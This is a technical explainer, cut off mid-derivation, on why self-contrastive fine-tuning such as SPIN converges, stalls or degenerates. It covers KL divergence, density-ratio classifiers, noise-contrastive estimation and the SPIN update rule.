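# When training a model to distinguish itself from human text converges, stalls or degenerates

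## What it means to train a model against its own text

Self-contrastive fine-tuning trains a language model to score human-written text above text produced by an earlier copy of itself. Developers usually run it for several rounds, generating fresh text from the newest copy each time. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning). In theory, training stops changing the model only when it gives every answer exactly as often as people do, but in published runs models tend to improve for a round or two and then level off or get worse. Explaining this difference requires a few ideas from probability, starting with the fact that a language model is itself a probability distribution.

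### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens of the answer so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

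$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. For any prompt, the model assigns some probability to every possible answer. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list.

A program generates an answer by drawing one token at a time according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares each draw to throwing a dart at random at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. The piece the dart hits is the next token, which the program appends before drawing again. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers, and an answer with probability 0.2 turns up about a fifth of the time. Most deployed systems adjust the probabilities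 before each draw. A low "temperature" makes the likely tokens more likely, and truncation removes the least likely ones. These adjustments help because, if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. But the adjusted text no longer follows the model's own distribution, as the theory of self-contrastive fine-tuning assumes it does.

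The target is the human distribution, $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$, which is the probability that whoever wrote the training answers would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Because the answers in Chen and colleagues' main experiments came from OpenAI's Turbo models, "demonstrator" is a safer word than "human" for the source. An answer with high probability under $p_{\text{data}}$ is typical of the demonstrators but not necessarily true, and a model that matched the distribution perfectly would make their mistakes at the same rate.

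### Supervised fine-tuning and the distance it reduces

The ordinary way to bring a model closer to its demonstrators is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers adjust $\theta$ to make the demonstrators' answers to prompts more probable, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the rest. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes the end state as a balance between all the examples, each pushing up the probability of its own answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the balance lies exactly at $p_{\text{data}}$.

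What SFT minimises, up to a constant, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators to the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. In the order above, called the forward direction, each answer is weighted by how often the demonstrators give it. Missed content, meaning text that demonstrators write and the model almost never produces, therefore carries a penalty that grows without limit as the model's probability nears zero. Invented content, which the model produces and demonstrators never write, adds nothing to the sum directly and raises the divergence only by taking probability away from real answers. The reverse direction swaps the two distributions, so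 the weights become the model's own probabilities. Invented content is then penalized heavily, while an answer that the model never gives drops out of the sum, as *TMPO* (2026) explains.

The choice of direction changes the target only when the model cannot match $p_{\text{data}}$. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) fitted a single bell curve to data from a mixture of several, which no single curve can match. The best fit in the forward direction had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83. The best fit in the reverse direction was narrower, with a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 1.63. The direction probably matters for large language models too, since nobody expects a network to match the distribution of human text exactly.

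Another weakness of SFT is that the network only practises continuing the demonstrators' text, not its own. A bad answer that the model tends to give therefore loses probability only as a side effect of good answers gaining it. Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already been through SFT and still found a persistent gap in quality between its answers and the demonstrators'. More SFT on the same data brought a plateau or lower scores, so they used the model's own answers as examples of what to avoid. The right penalty for those answers depends on how much more often the model gives them than the demonstrators do, but $p_{\text{data}}$ is unknown for text that a model has just generated. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, faces the same problem with the reverse KL divergence and handles it in the standard way, with a classifier.

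### How a classifier estimates a ratio

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. Someone collects 1,000 answers from the demonstrators and 1,000 from the model, shuffles them, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer came from a demonstrator.

| Answer | From demonstrators | From the model | Best classifier output | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
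| A | 600 | 200 | 0.75 | 3 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.2 |

Of the 800 answers that read A, 600 came from demonstrators, so the best possible output for A is 600/800, or 0.75. The same count works for any answer. With equal numbers from each source, the best classifier is

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), which proposed training a generator against a separate classifier. Rearranging their result gives the density ratio, $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{model}}=D/(1-D)$, as *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) sets out; for A that is 0.75/0.25, or 3. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still relies on this argument to train a very different kind of text generator.

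Multiplying the model's probabilities by these ratios corrects them exactly. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, multiplied by 3, 1 and 0.2, become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the demonstrators' distribution. Once the model matches that distribution, every ratio is 1, so the model needs no further correction and the best classifier outputs one half for every input.

Counting doesn't work with real text because two long answers are almost never identical. A classifier has to estimate the ratio for a new text from its resemblance to others, and Goodfellow warns that this estimate is subject to the usual problems of overfitting and underfitting. The estimate is least reliable for kinds of text that one source almost never produces, because the classifier has examples of them only from the other source.

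### One round, step by step

Self-contrastive fine-tuning uses the language model itself for scoring, with no separate classifier. Training starts from a model that has been through SFT, and each round has four steps.

1. Freeze a copy of the current model and sample an answer from it to each prompt in the SFT data.
2. Pair each sampled answer (the negative example) with the demonstrator's answer to the same prompt (the positive example). In one pair from Chen and colleagues, the question was how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The demonstrator's answer disclaimed current data and named buses; the model's gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, probably made up.
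3. Train the model on the pairs until it scores the positive examples above the negative ones. In SPIN, the score of an answer depends on how far its probability has risen or fallen since the frozen copy.
4. Put the newly trained model in place of the old frozen copy, and go back to the first step.

Training pushes an answer's probability up or down based only on whether the demonstrator or the model wrote it, with no judgment of which answer is better. It therefore pushes down the probability of the model's answer even when that answer is better than the demonstrator's. This is consistent with the aim, which is to match the demonstrator's distribution of answers rather than to give the best answers.

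Returning to the first step to sample new answers also matters. Once the model has changed, the old samples reflect an earlier version of it, and the ratios they imply are out of date. *SPACE* (2025), a later variant of the method, compared more passes over the same sampled answers with training on newly sampled ones, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. The new samples brought substantial further gains.

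If the model equals $p_{\text{data}}$, positive and negative examples come from the same distribution. Any answer is then equally likely to be the positive or the negative example in a pair, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel on average. This makes $p_{\text{data}}$ a plausible fixed point of training, but there may be others, and a run starting from a real model may never reach it.

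### Converging, stalling and degenerating

A run converges if the model approaches the human distribution round by round and stays there. Checking this takes two measurements, because each covers a weakness of the other. The first is the average log-probability that the model gives to held-out human answers. This equals a constant minus the forward KL divergence, so when it rises, the model has moved closer to the human distribution. But the constant is unknown for real text, so this measurement cannot show that the divergence has reached zero. The second is the accuracy of a classifier trained from scratch after the round to distinguish the model's text from human text, and tested on new prompts. If the two distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than 50%, but a poor classifier may also score 50% on text that a better one could tell apart.

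A run has stalled if another round changes neither the log-probability of unseen human answers nor the model's own samples by more than noise, but a newly trained classifier can still tell those samples from human answers better than chance. Without the classifier, a stall looks just like convergence. The training loss can't distinguish the two, because it measures change from the last frozen copy, and that change can be small in both cases.

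A run degenerates if the model moves away from the human distribution. The signs are that unseen human answers become less probable under the model, that newly trained classifiers can tell its answers from human ones more easily each round, or that its answers become less varied or worse than the demonstrators' own. A model that starts out more erratic than the demonstrators should become less varied, so a drop in variety counts as a loss only if it goes below their level. A run can also move toward the human distribution for two rounds and away from it in the third.

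### Why benchmark scores do not settle it

Chen and colleagues report SPIN's progress mainly as scores on benchmarks, sets of test questions that mostly have known answers. These scores measure how often the model is right, not how closely its distribution of answers matches the demonstrators'. In the three-answer example, suppose A is correct. The model initially scores 20%, and the best classifier distinguishes its answers from the demonstrators' with 70% accuracy. If training makes the model always answer A, its score rises to 100%, but the best classifier is still 70% accurate, because only the demonstrators now answer B or C. A model that matched the demonstrators perfectly would score 60%.

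Something similar happens in real training. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained models for several rounds on their own answers to mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on the first attempt generally rose, then flattened or slipped after four or five rounds. In samples of 50 answers per problem from Mistral-7B, the variety of wording, meaning and equations fell among both right and wrong answers. The model from the first round could also solve nearly all of the problems counted as "newly solved" in later rounds if it had up to 64 tries, so most of the gain came from shifting probability toward answers that the model could already give. Wu and colleagues selected or paired answers by correctness, which SPIN does not do, and they did not measure distance to a human distribution. Their result shows only that a score can rise while variety shrinks,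 but that is enough to rule the score out as a test of convergence.

The two measures can also diverge when the training signal is resemblance itself. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was rewarded when a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified its answers as DeepSeek's own, so the target was another model's text rather than human text. On commonsense questions, the small model's accuracy rose by 12.4 percentage points, while its rate of passing for the stronger model rose only from 17.6% to 22.3%. DeepSeek was a weak judge on these questions, identifying just 34.7% of its own answers. Across the experiment's four subjects, the rate of passing rose throughout training, but accuracy often peaked at an earlier checkpoint.

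## Self-contrastive estimation: the case where the method equals maximum likelihood

The theory behind self-contrastive fine-tuning predates SPIN. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed learning a distribution by training a model to tell real data from artificial noise. If the noise comes from a copy of the current model, refreshed at every update, the expected update is exactly half that of maximum likelihood, which for a language model is SFT. Almost the same result holds at the start of every SPIN round, and it limits what the model's own answers can contribute.

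### Learning a distribution from known noise

Noise-contrastive estimation uses samples of the data and samples from a noise distribution $q$ with known probabilities. The classifier that separates them has no parameters of its own. It is the formula for the best classifier, with the model in place of the data:

$$D_\theta(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)+q(y)}$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the average log-probability that this classifier gives to the correct source:

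$$V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\log D_\theta(y)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\log\big(1-D_\theta(y)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts drawn from the distribution in its subscript. The best possible classifier is $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+q)$, and $D_\theta$ equals it only if $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$. If the old model is the noise in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best classifier outputs 0.75 for A. $D_\theta$ can match that only if the model's probability for A rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is the demonstrators' probability for A.

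Noise-contrastive estimation was meant for models that give each input a positive score without making the scores add up to one. Turning these scores into probabilities means dividing by their total, which often takes too much computation. Maximum likelihood can't learn the scaling constant as an extra parameter, because raising it makes every training example more probable without limit. But noise-contrastive estimation can, because too large a constant makes the classifier mistake noise for data. This reason for using the method doesn't apply to language models. Softmax already makes their probabilities add up to one, so they can be trained directly with maximum likelihood.

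Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true parameters as the amount of data grows. They assume that some parameter setting reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly, that training finds the global maximum, and that the average over the samples approaches its true value uniformly across all parameter settings. They also impose a condition on the rank of a matrix, which ensures that any small change to the true parameters detectably changes the probabilities. Large networks generally fail this last condition because many settings of their parameters produce the same distribution, so at most we can expect their distribution to converge.

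The remaining condition is that the noise has positive probability wherever the data does. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's example is that you cannot learn a distribution over positive numbers from noise that is always negative. A language model meets this condition in theory, because softmax gives every token some probability. But truncated sampling violates it, and in any real run an answer with probability $10^{-50}$ will never appear among the samples.

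### Goodfellow's proof

The choice of noise matters in practice because a classifier can separate unstructured noise from the data without learning much about either. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model to the data and using it as the noise. In *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, Goodfellow (2014) went further and copied the model being trained into the noise distribution after every learning step, which he called self-contrastive estimation.

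At the moment of copying, $q$ and $p_\theta$ are equal, but only $p_\theta$ varies with $\theta$. If $q$ varied too, the classifier would output one half for any $\theta$ and the gradient would be zero. Writing $\nabla$ for the derivatives with respect to the parameters, the two parts of the objective have gradients

$$\nabla\log D_\theta=\frac{q}{p_\theta+q}\,\nabla\log p_\theta,\qquad \nabla\log(1-D_\theta)=-\frac{p_\theta}{p_\theta+q}\,\nabla\log p_\theta$$

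Once the derivatives are in hand, it is safe to use the fact that $q=p_\theta$, which makes both fractions one half:

$$\nabla V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\nabla\log p_\theta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\nabla\log p_\theta$$

The average over the data is the maximum-likelihood gradient. The average over the model's own samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\nabla\log p_\theta=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

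That leaves half the maximum-likelihood gradient, and a learning rate twice as large makes up for the half. (One line of the published proof leaves out a derivative sign, which is only a typo.)

The example shows this cancellation. Suppose the three probabilities come from a softmax over three scores, and the model currently gives A a probability of 0.2. The derivative of $\log p_\theta(y)$ with respect to A's score is 0.8 when $y$ is A and −0.2 otherwise. Its average over the model's answers is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, and its average over the demonstrators' answers is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4. SFT therefore raises A's score at a rate of 0.4, and self-contrastive estimation raises it at a rate of 0.2.

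The last step of the cancellation depends on the probabilities adding up to one. If the model has a free constant, the total can change, and the model's own samples then keep it from growing. The probabilities must also be strictly positive, because the sum divides by $p_\theta(y)$. If the model gave some answer a probability of exactly zero, $\log p_\theta$ would have no gradient there, and training on a demonstrator's answer of that kind could not raise its probability.

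Goodfellow also points out that the two objectives differ even though their gradients are equal. Maximum likelihood maximizes the same function throughout training, while self-contrastive estimation builds a new one at every step. Each new function starts at $-2\log 2$ because the classifier can't distinguish the model from an identical copy. A plot of this objective during training would therefore be flat whether or not the model was improving.

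### The pairwise loss at the start of a round

SPIN differs from this scheme in two ways. It keeps the copy frozen for a whole round, and it compares answers in pairs. For a demonstrator's answer $y$ and a sampled answer $y'$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-\lambda m}\big),\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more the demonstrator's answer has gained than the model's since the copy was made. The following short derivation of the first update is original rather than taken from a published paper. Differentiating the loss gives

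$$\nabla\ell=-\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{\lambda m}}\,\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y')\big)$$

At the first step of a round, the model is identical to its frozen copy. Every margin is then zero, and the fraction is $\lambda/2$ for every pair. Averaged over the model's answers, $\nabla\log p_\theta(y')$ vanishes for the same reason as in Goodfellow's proof. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla\ell=\frac{\lambda}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\nabla\big(-\log p_\theta(y)\big)$$

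which is $\lambda/2$ times the SFT gradient.

*On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2024) has a result that agrees with this for $\lambda=1$. It studies a variant in which a model has to pick the one real example out of a set that also contains $J$ noise samples. It proves that when the noise comes from the model itself, the expected gradient is $J/(J+1)$ times that of maximum likelihood. With a single noise sample, the loss becomes the one above with $\lambda=1$, and the factor is one half. The paper also shows that the noise samples in that setting estimate how the total of the model's unnormalised scores changes with the parameters. In a language model this total is always one, so the samples estimate a quantity that is already known to be zero.

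The derivation assumes that the sampled answers follow the model's own distribution, but developers often adjust sampling in ways that violate this assumption. At a temperature of one half, the model in the example would give answer C about 66% of the time instead of 50%. The extra negative examples would then lower the score for C even if the demonstrators gave it exactly 50% of the time. A model that already matched $p_{\text{data}}$ would therefore move away from it on the first update.

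### Where an advantage over SFT could come from

At the first step, then, the model's own answers contribute nothing to the average update, but they do add variance, meaning random error in the updates. In the example, a single demonstrator's answer gives the halved gradient for A's score a variance of 0.06. Adding a sampled answer raises the variance to 0.10 without changing the average. If the model already matched the demonstrators, the sampled answer would double the variance. This agrees with Gutmann and Hyvärinen's result that, for a normalised model with noise equal to the data and equal numbers of each, the final estimate has twice the variance of maximum likelihood. They found that the factor falls to 1.1 with ten noise samples per data point.

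SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT, often on the same answers. If that training ran to convergence, the SFT gradient on those answers is close to zero, and so is $\lambda/2$ times that gradient. The first updates of a round would then be mostly random error. Any advantage over more SFT must come from later steps in the round, from the limited number of samples, or from regularisation, which restrains how training changes the model.

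Later steps are different because the model has moved away from the fixed copy. The average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ over the copy's answers is no longer zero, and subtracting it pushes the model further from the copy, roughly in the direction it has already moved. This speeds up progress if the early updates were good, but it also amplifies early random errors. As the margins grow, the factor $\lambda/(1+e^{\lambda m})$ shrinks and the push weakens.

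With limited samples, the average over the model's answers isn't exactly zero even at the first step. Training repeatedly on the same sampled answers can lower their probability without necessarily lowering the probability of similar ones. The regularising effect comes from the shape of the loss. SFT keeps rewarding higher probability for a training answer after the model has memorised it, while the pairwise loss levels off once a pair is well separated.

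None of this shows that freezing the copy for longer helps in itself, and there is some evidence against it. In *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, Xu (2022) trained image models against frozen earlier copies of themselves and varied the number of updates between refreshes. Shorter intervals gave better images. But Xu's models were unnormalised, so their samples carried information that a language model's samples don't, and the result may not hold for text.

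### When noise and data are far apart

Goodfellow's result is that with a fresh copy of the model at every step, the expected gradient points in the same direction as the maximum likelihood gradient, even if the model's text is nothing like the data. This guarantee does not hold for a frozen copy, and the further the copy's text is from the data, the harder it is to learn to tell the two apart completely.

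*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this difficulty the density chasm. If two distributions barely overlap, a classifier can separate their samples almost perfectly even when its estimate of the density ratio is very poor. Suppose the true ratio for some text is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the classifier implies $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The estimate is too low by a factor of 22,000, but on a data example the error adds only 0.000045 to the log-loss, so training does little to correct it.

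Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated this with two bell curves centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. With 10,000 samples, their estimate of the ratio was far off. Their classifier had a single parameter, could represent the true ratio exactly, and was fitted by grid search, so neither the model nor the optimiser could have caused the error. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

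In their experiments, estimates usually went wrong once the KL divergence passed about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). This threshold is rough, since the divergence from the narrow curve to the wide one in their example is only about 13 nats. Long answers can easily reach such values because the divergence adds up over tokens. After SFT, a model may well have an average gap of 0.1 nats per token, which comes to 30 nats over 300 tokens.

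To fix this, they built a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimated the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiplied the results. On the bell curves, this gave a better answer with 100 samples than the ordinary method did with 100,000. They also tried it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, starting from simple Gaussian noise that needed 2.01 bits per pixel to describe the images. The ordinary method ended between 1.96 and 2.01 bits, depending on how they estimated it, and the chain ended below 1.4. When they used a good neural model of the digits as the noise, at 1.12 bits, both methods ended at about 1.09.

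Several rounds of self-contrastive fine-tuning slightly resemble such a chain, since each new copy of the model should be closer to the data than the last. But SPIN compares the newest copy with the human data in every round, whereas every classifier in Rhodes and colleagues' method compares close neighbours. SPIN's first round therefore has to cover the whole gap between the initial model and the data.

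Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) argue in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* that more data would not solve the problem. They took two bell curves of standard deviation 1 with means a distance $R$ apart and assumed unlimited samples. If the model starts equal to the noise, the loss begins at $\log 2$, about 0.69. At the correct answer it is roughly $e^{-R^2/8}$, which for $R=10$ is about 0.000004. The loss is so flat around the correct answer that ordinary gradient descent takes a number of steps exponential in $R^2$ to get near it. So does Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope, because its standard step size has to be tiny on such a surface. This happens even though the loss is convex and so has no false minima.

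A gradient formula from a more recent paper makes the flatness easier to understand. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, write the gradient in a form equivalent to

$$\nabla V=\sum_y \frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)+q(y)}\,\big(p_{\text{data}}(y)-p_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$$

If the fraction were the same for every $y$, this would be a multiple of the maximum-likelihood gradient. The fraction is one half everywhere when the copy is fresh, which gives Goodfellow's result again. With a frozen copy, it shrinks for any text that the model has learned to produce and the copy rarely produced. Suppose demonstrators give some answer 20% of the time and the frozen copy gives it once in a million. By the time the model gives it once in a thousand, the fraction has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.001, so training has nearly stopped correcting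 the answer even though it is still 200 times too rare.

Liu and colleagues addressed this by giving every step a fixed length, however small the gradient. They proved that this reduces the number of steps needed for their bell curves from exponential to polynomial in $R$. By also replacing the logarithmic loss with an exponential one, they obtained a similar guarantee for a much wider family of distributions, though they warn that this loss can be numerically unstable when the distributions are far apart. Fixed-length steps also lowered the loss faster in their tests on MNIST. Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that also rescales its steps, so the exponential lower bound doesn't directly apply to that training. The vanishing fraction still applies, but rescaling can hide it as long as the small gradients stand out from the random error.

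Yu and colleagues multiply the noise part of the objective by a constant $M$, which changes the fraction to $Mq/(p_\theta+Mq)$. As $M$ grows, this fraction approaches one for every text, and the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood. The squared bias falls as $1/M^2$, but the variance can grow as $M^2$ divided by the number of samples, so an intermediate $M$ is best. They tested this on a diffusion model fine-tuned to generate small photographs in ten steps, and measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. Raising $M$ from 1 to 100 lowered FID from 3.93 to 2.99. They leave language models to future work, where the large-$M$ limit would be SFT, which is already available.

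### Whether the model's own text is the best noise

Distant noise works badly, but the data distribution itself is generally not the ideal noise either. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) showed this in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* by looking for the noise that gives the most precise estimate from a fixed total number of samples. For the variance of a bell curve, with as many noise samples as data samples, the best bell-shaped noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data. For the mean, the best noise was off to one side. So the negative examples in self-contrastive methods, which should come to resemble human text as the model improves, do not generally approach the ideal noise.

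They then dropped the requirement that the noise be bell-shaped and derived a formula for two limiting cases: noise very close to the data, and far more noise samples than data. For a single parameter, the best noise is

$$q(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\big|\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big|$$

with the gradient taken at the true parameter. This favours common examples whose probability would change quickly if the parameter changed. In the variance problem the formula gives no weight at all to points exactly one standard deviation from the mean, where a slight change in variance leaves the density as it was. Such points say nothing about the variance, so contrasting them with data is a waste of samples. Nobody can apply the formula exactly, since it requires the distribution that training is trying to find, and Chehab and colleagues checked it only on problems with one parameter.

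Olmin and colleagues use a different criterion and reach a conclusion more favourable to self-contrast. They argue that the noise should match the current model rather than the data, because the expected gradient is then proportional to that of maximum likelihood throughout training. In their test with five-dimensional Gaussian distributions, the model converged to the data distribution fastest when the noise was updated to match the model at every step, faster even than when the noise was drawn from the data distribution itself. This supports refreshing the negative examples often, but they compared this approach only with other kinds of noise. Since its expected gradient is proportional to that of maximum likelihood, the result gives no reason to expect it to improve on maximum likelihood.

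Neither result changes what training converges to in theory, which is $p_{\text{data}}$ for any noise that covers the data. The choice of noise affects only how quickly and precisely training gets there. The same is true of the ratio of noise to data. Chehab and colleagues found that equal numbers of noise and data samples are optimal when the two distributions match, but that otherwise the best share of noise is usually below half. SPIN pairs each human answer with one sampled answer, so its ratio is sure to be optimal only once the model matches the demonstrators.

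## The SPIN update rule and where it comes to rest

In noise-contrastive estimation, the best classifier recovers the human distribution whatever the noise. SPIN instead multiplies the log density ratio by λ before comparing answers, so the best model at the end of a round equals $p_{\text{data}}$ only if λ is 1. Otherwise, the model stops short of the human distribution or goes past it, and λ also determines whether later rounds shrink or enlarge the error.

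### The game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from a game between two players. The opponent is the frozen copy $p_t$. The main player is a scoring function $f$, which should give high values to the demonstrators' answers and low values to the opponent's. Maximising the average of $f(y)-f(y')$ directly would not work, because that difference has no upper limit and training could push the opponent's scores down forever. They minimise a loss that levels off instead:

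$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(y)-f(y')\big),\qquad \ell(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$$

The opponent then moves. It should favour answers that $f$ scores highly, but without straying too far from where it was:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}f(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $p_t$. The solution is $\hat p(y)\propto p_t(y)\,e^{f(y)/\lambda}$, where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its total. This is the solution because the quantity to maximise equals $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ plus a constant, so it is largest when $p=\hat p$.

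In general, no network need be able to produce $\hat p$. Chen and colleagues get around this by allowing only scoring functions of the form $f(y)=\lambda\log\big(p_\theta(y)/p_t(y)\big)$. Substituting this into the solution gives $\hat p=p_\theta$, so the network that has learned to score answers is already the improved opponent, and one optimisation does both jobs. Putting the same $f$ into the main player's loss gives the SPIN loss:

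$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_t(y)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y')}{p_t(y')}\right)$$

This is the pairwise loss $\log(1+e^{-\lambda m})$, averaged over pairs. It has the same formula as the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers ranked by people or another model. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) therefore treats each SPIN round as DPO with the previous model as the reference model.

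### A resting point

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. It also assumes that the loss function $\ell$ is convex, never increases, and has a negative slope at zero, all of which hold for the logistic loss above. The theorem has two parts:

- If $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, the current parameters are a global minimum of the SPIN loss for every $\lambda\ge 0$.
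- If $p_t\neq p_{\text{data}}$, there is a suitably chosen λ for which the current parameters are not a global minimum.

The proof of the first part uses the symmetry between positive and negative examples when both come from the same distribution. Averaging the loss over the two orders of a pair gives $\tfrac12[\ell(\lambda m)+\ell(-\lambda m)]$, which is at least $\ell(0)=\log 2$ because $\ell$ is convex. The current parameters make every margin zero, so they reach that minimum.

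For the second part, Chen and colleagues compare the current model with $p_{\text{data}}$ itself. When λ is small, the loss of $p_{\text{data}}$ is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\lambda}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_t)+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_{\text{data}})\big]$$

which is below $\log 2$ whenever the two distributions differ. The argument covers only values of λ below some unknown limit, which is why the theorem says "suitably chosen".

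By the symmetry argument, any change to the model's probabilities at this resting point raises the average logistic loss, but only slowly. With λ = 0.1, a margin of one nat adds only about $\lambda^2/8$, or 0.00125, so random error can easily hide the pull back toward the human distribution. Two later papers say the training signal disappears there altogether. *SPACE* considers the case where the generated answer is identical to the demonstrator's. The margin is then zero whatever the parameters, so the loss is constant and any model is optimal. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the same of the point where the two distributions are equal. But two draws from the same distribution are usually different answers, and their margin does depend on the parameters.

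Theorem 5.2 therefore identifies a fixed point, but it doesn't prove that training reaches it. A process can have a fixed point and still move away from it whenever it starts anywhere else. Liao and colleagues overlook this when they write that the fixed-point property "guarantees convergence in principle". Whether SPIN converges depends on how a round of training changes a model that doesn't yet match the demonstrators.

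### What one exact round does

Theorem 5.4 answers this for the logistic loss, assuming that training finds the global minimum of the average loss and that the network can represent the resulting distribution. The proof looks at two answers, $y$ and $y'$. Pairs with $y$ as the positive example and $y'$ as the negative one occur with frequency $a=p_{\text{data}}(y)\,p_t(y')$. The reverse pairs occur with frequency $b=p_{\text{data}}(y')\,p_t(y)$. If $s=f(y)-f(y')$, these pairs contribute $a\,\ell(s)+b\,\ell(-s)$ to the loss, which is smallest at $s=\log(a/b)$. Hence

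$$f(y)-f(y')=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y')}{p_t(y')}$$

The best score is thus the log density ratio, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. It doesn't depend on λ. What depends on λ is how far the model has to move to express that score, because SPIN defines the score as λ times the change in log-probability. Setting $\lambda\log(p_{t+1}/p_t)$ equal to the log density ratio plus a constant gives the update rule:

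$$p_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose demonstrators give some answer four times as often as the model does. Before normalization, a round with λ = 1 multiplies that answer's weight by four, which is the right correction. A round with λ = 2 only doubles the weight, while λ = 0.5 multiplies it by 16 and λ = 0.1 by about a million.

The rule leaves the model unchanged only if the density ratio is the same for every answer, which means the two distributions are equal. So under the assumptions of Theorem 5.4, the human distribution is the only fixed point for every positive λ. This result is stronger than the second part of Theorem 5.2.

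### The gap after many rounds

The effect of repeating the rule follows from a short derivation, which is original rather than taken from Chen and colleagues. Let $g_t(y)=\log p_{\text{data}}(y)-\log p_t(y)$ be the log gap between the model and the demonstrators. Taking logarithms of the update rule gives

$$g_{t+1}(y)=\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)g_t(y)+c_t$$

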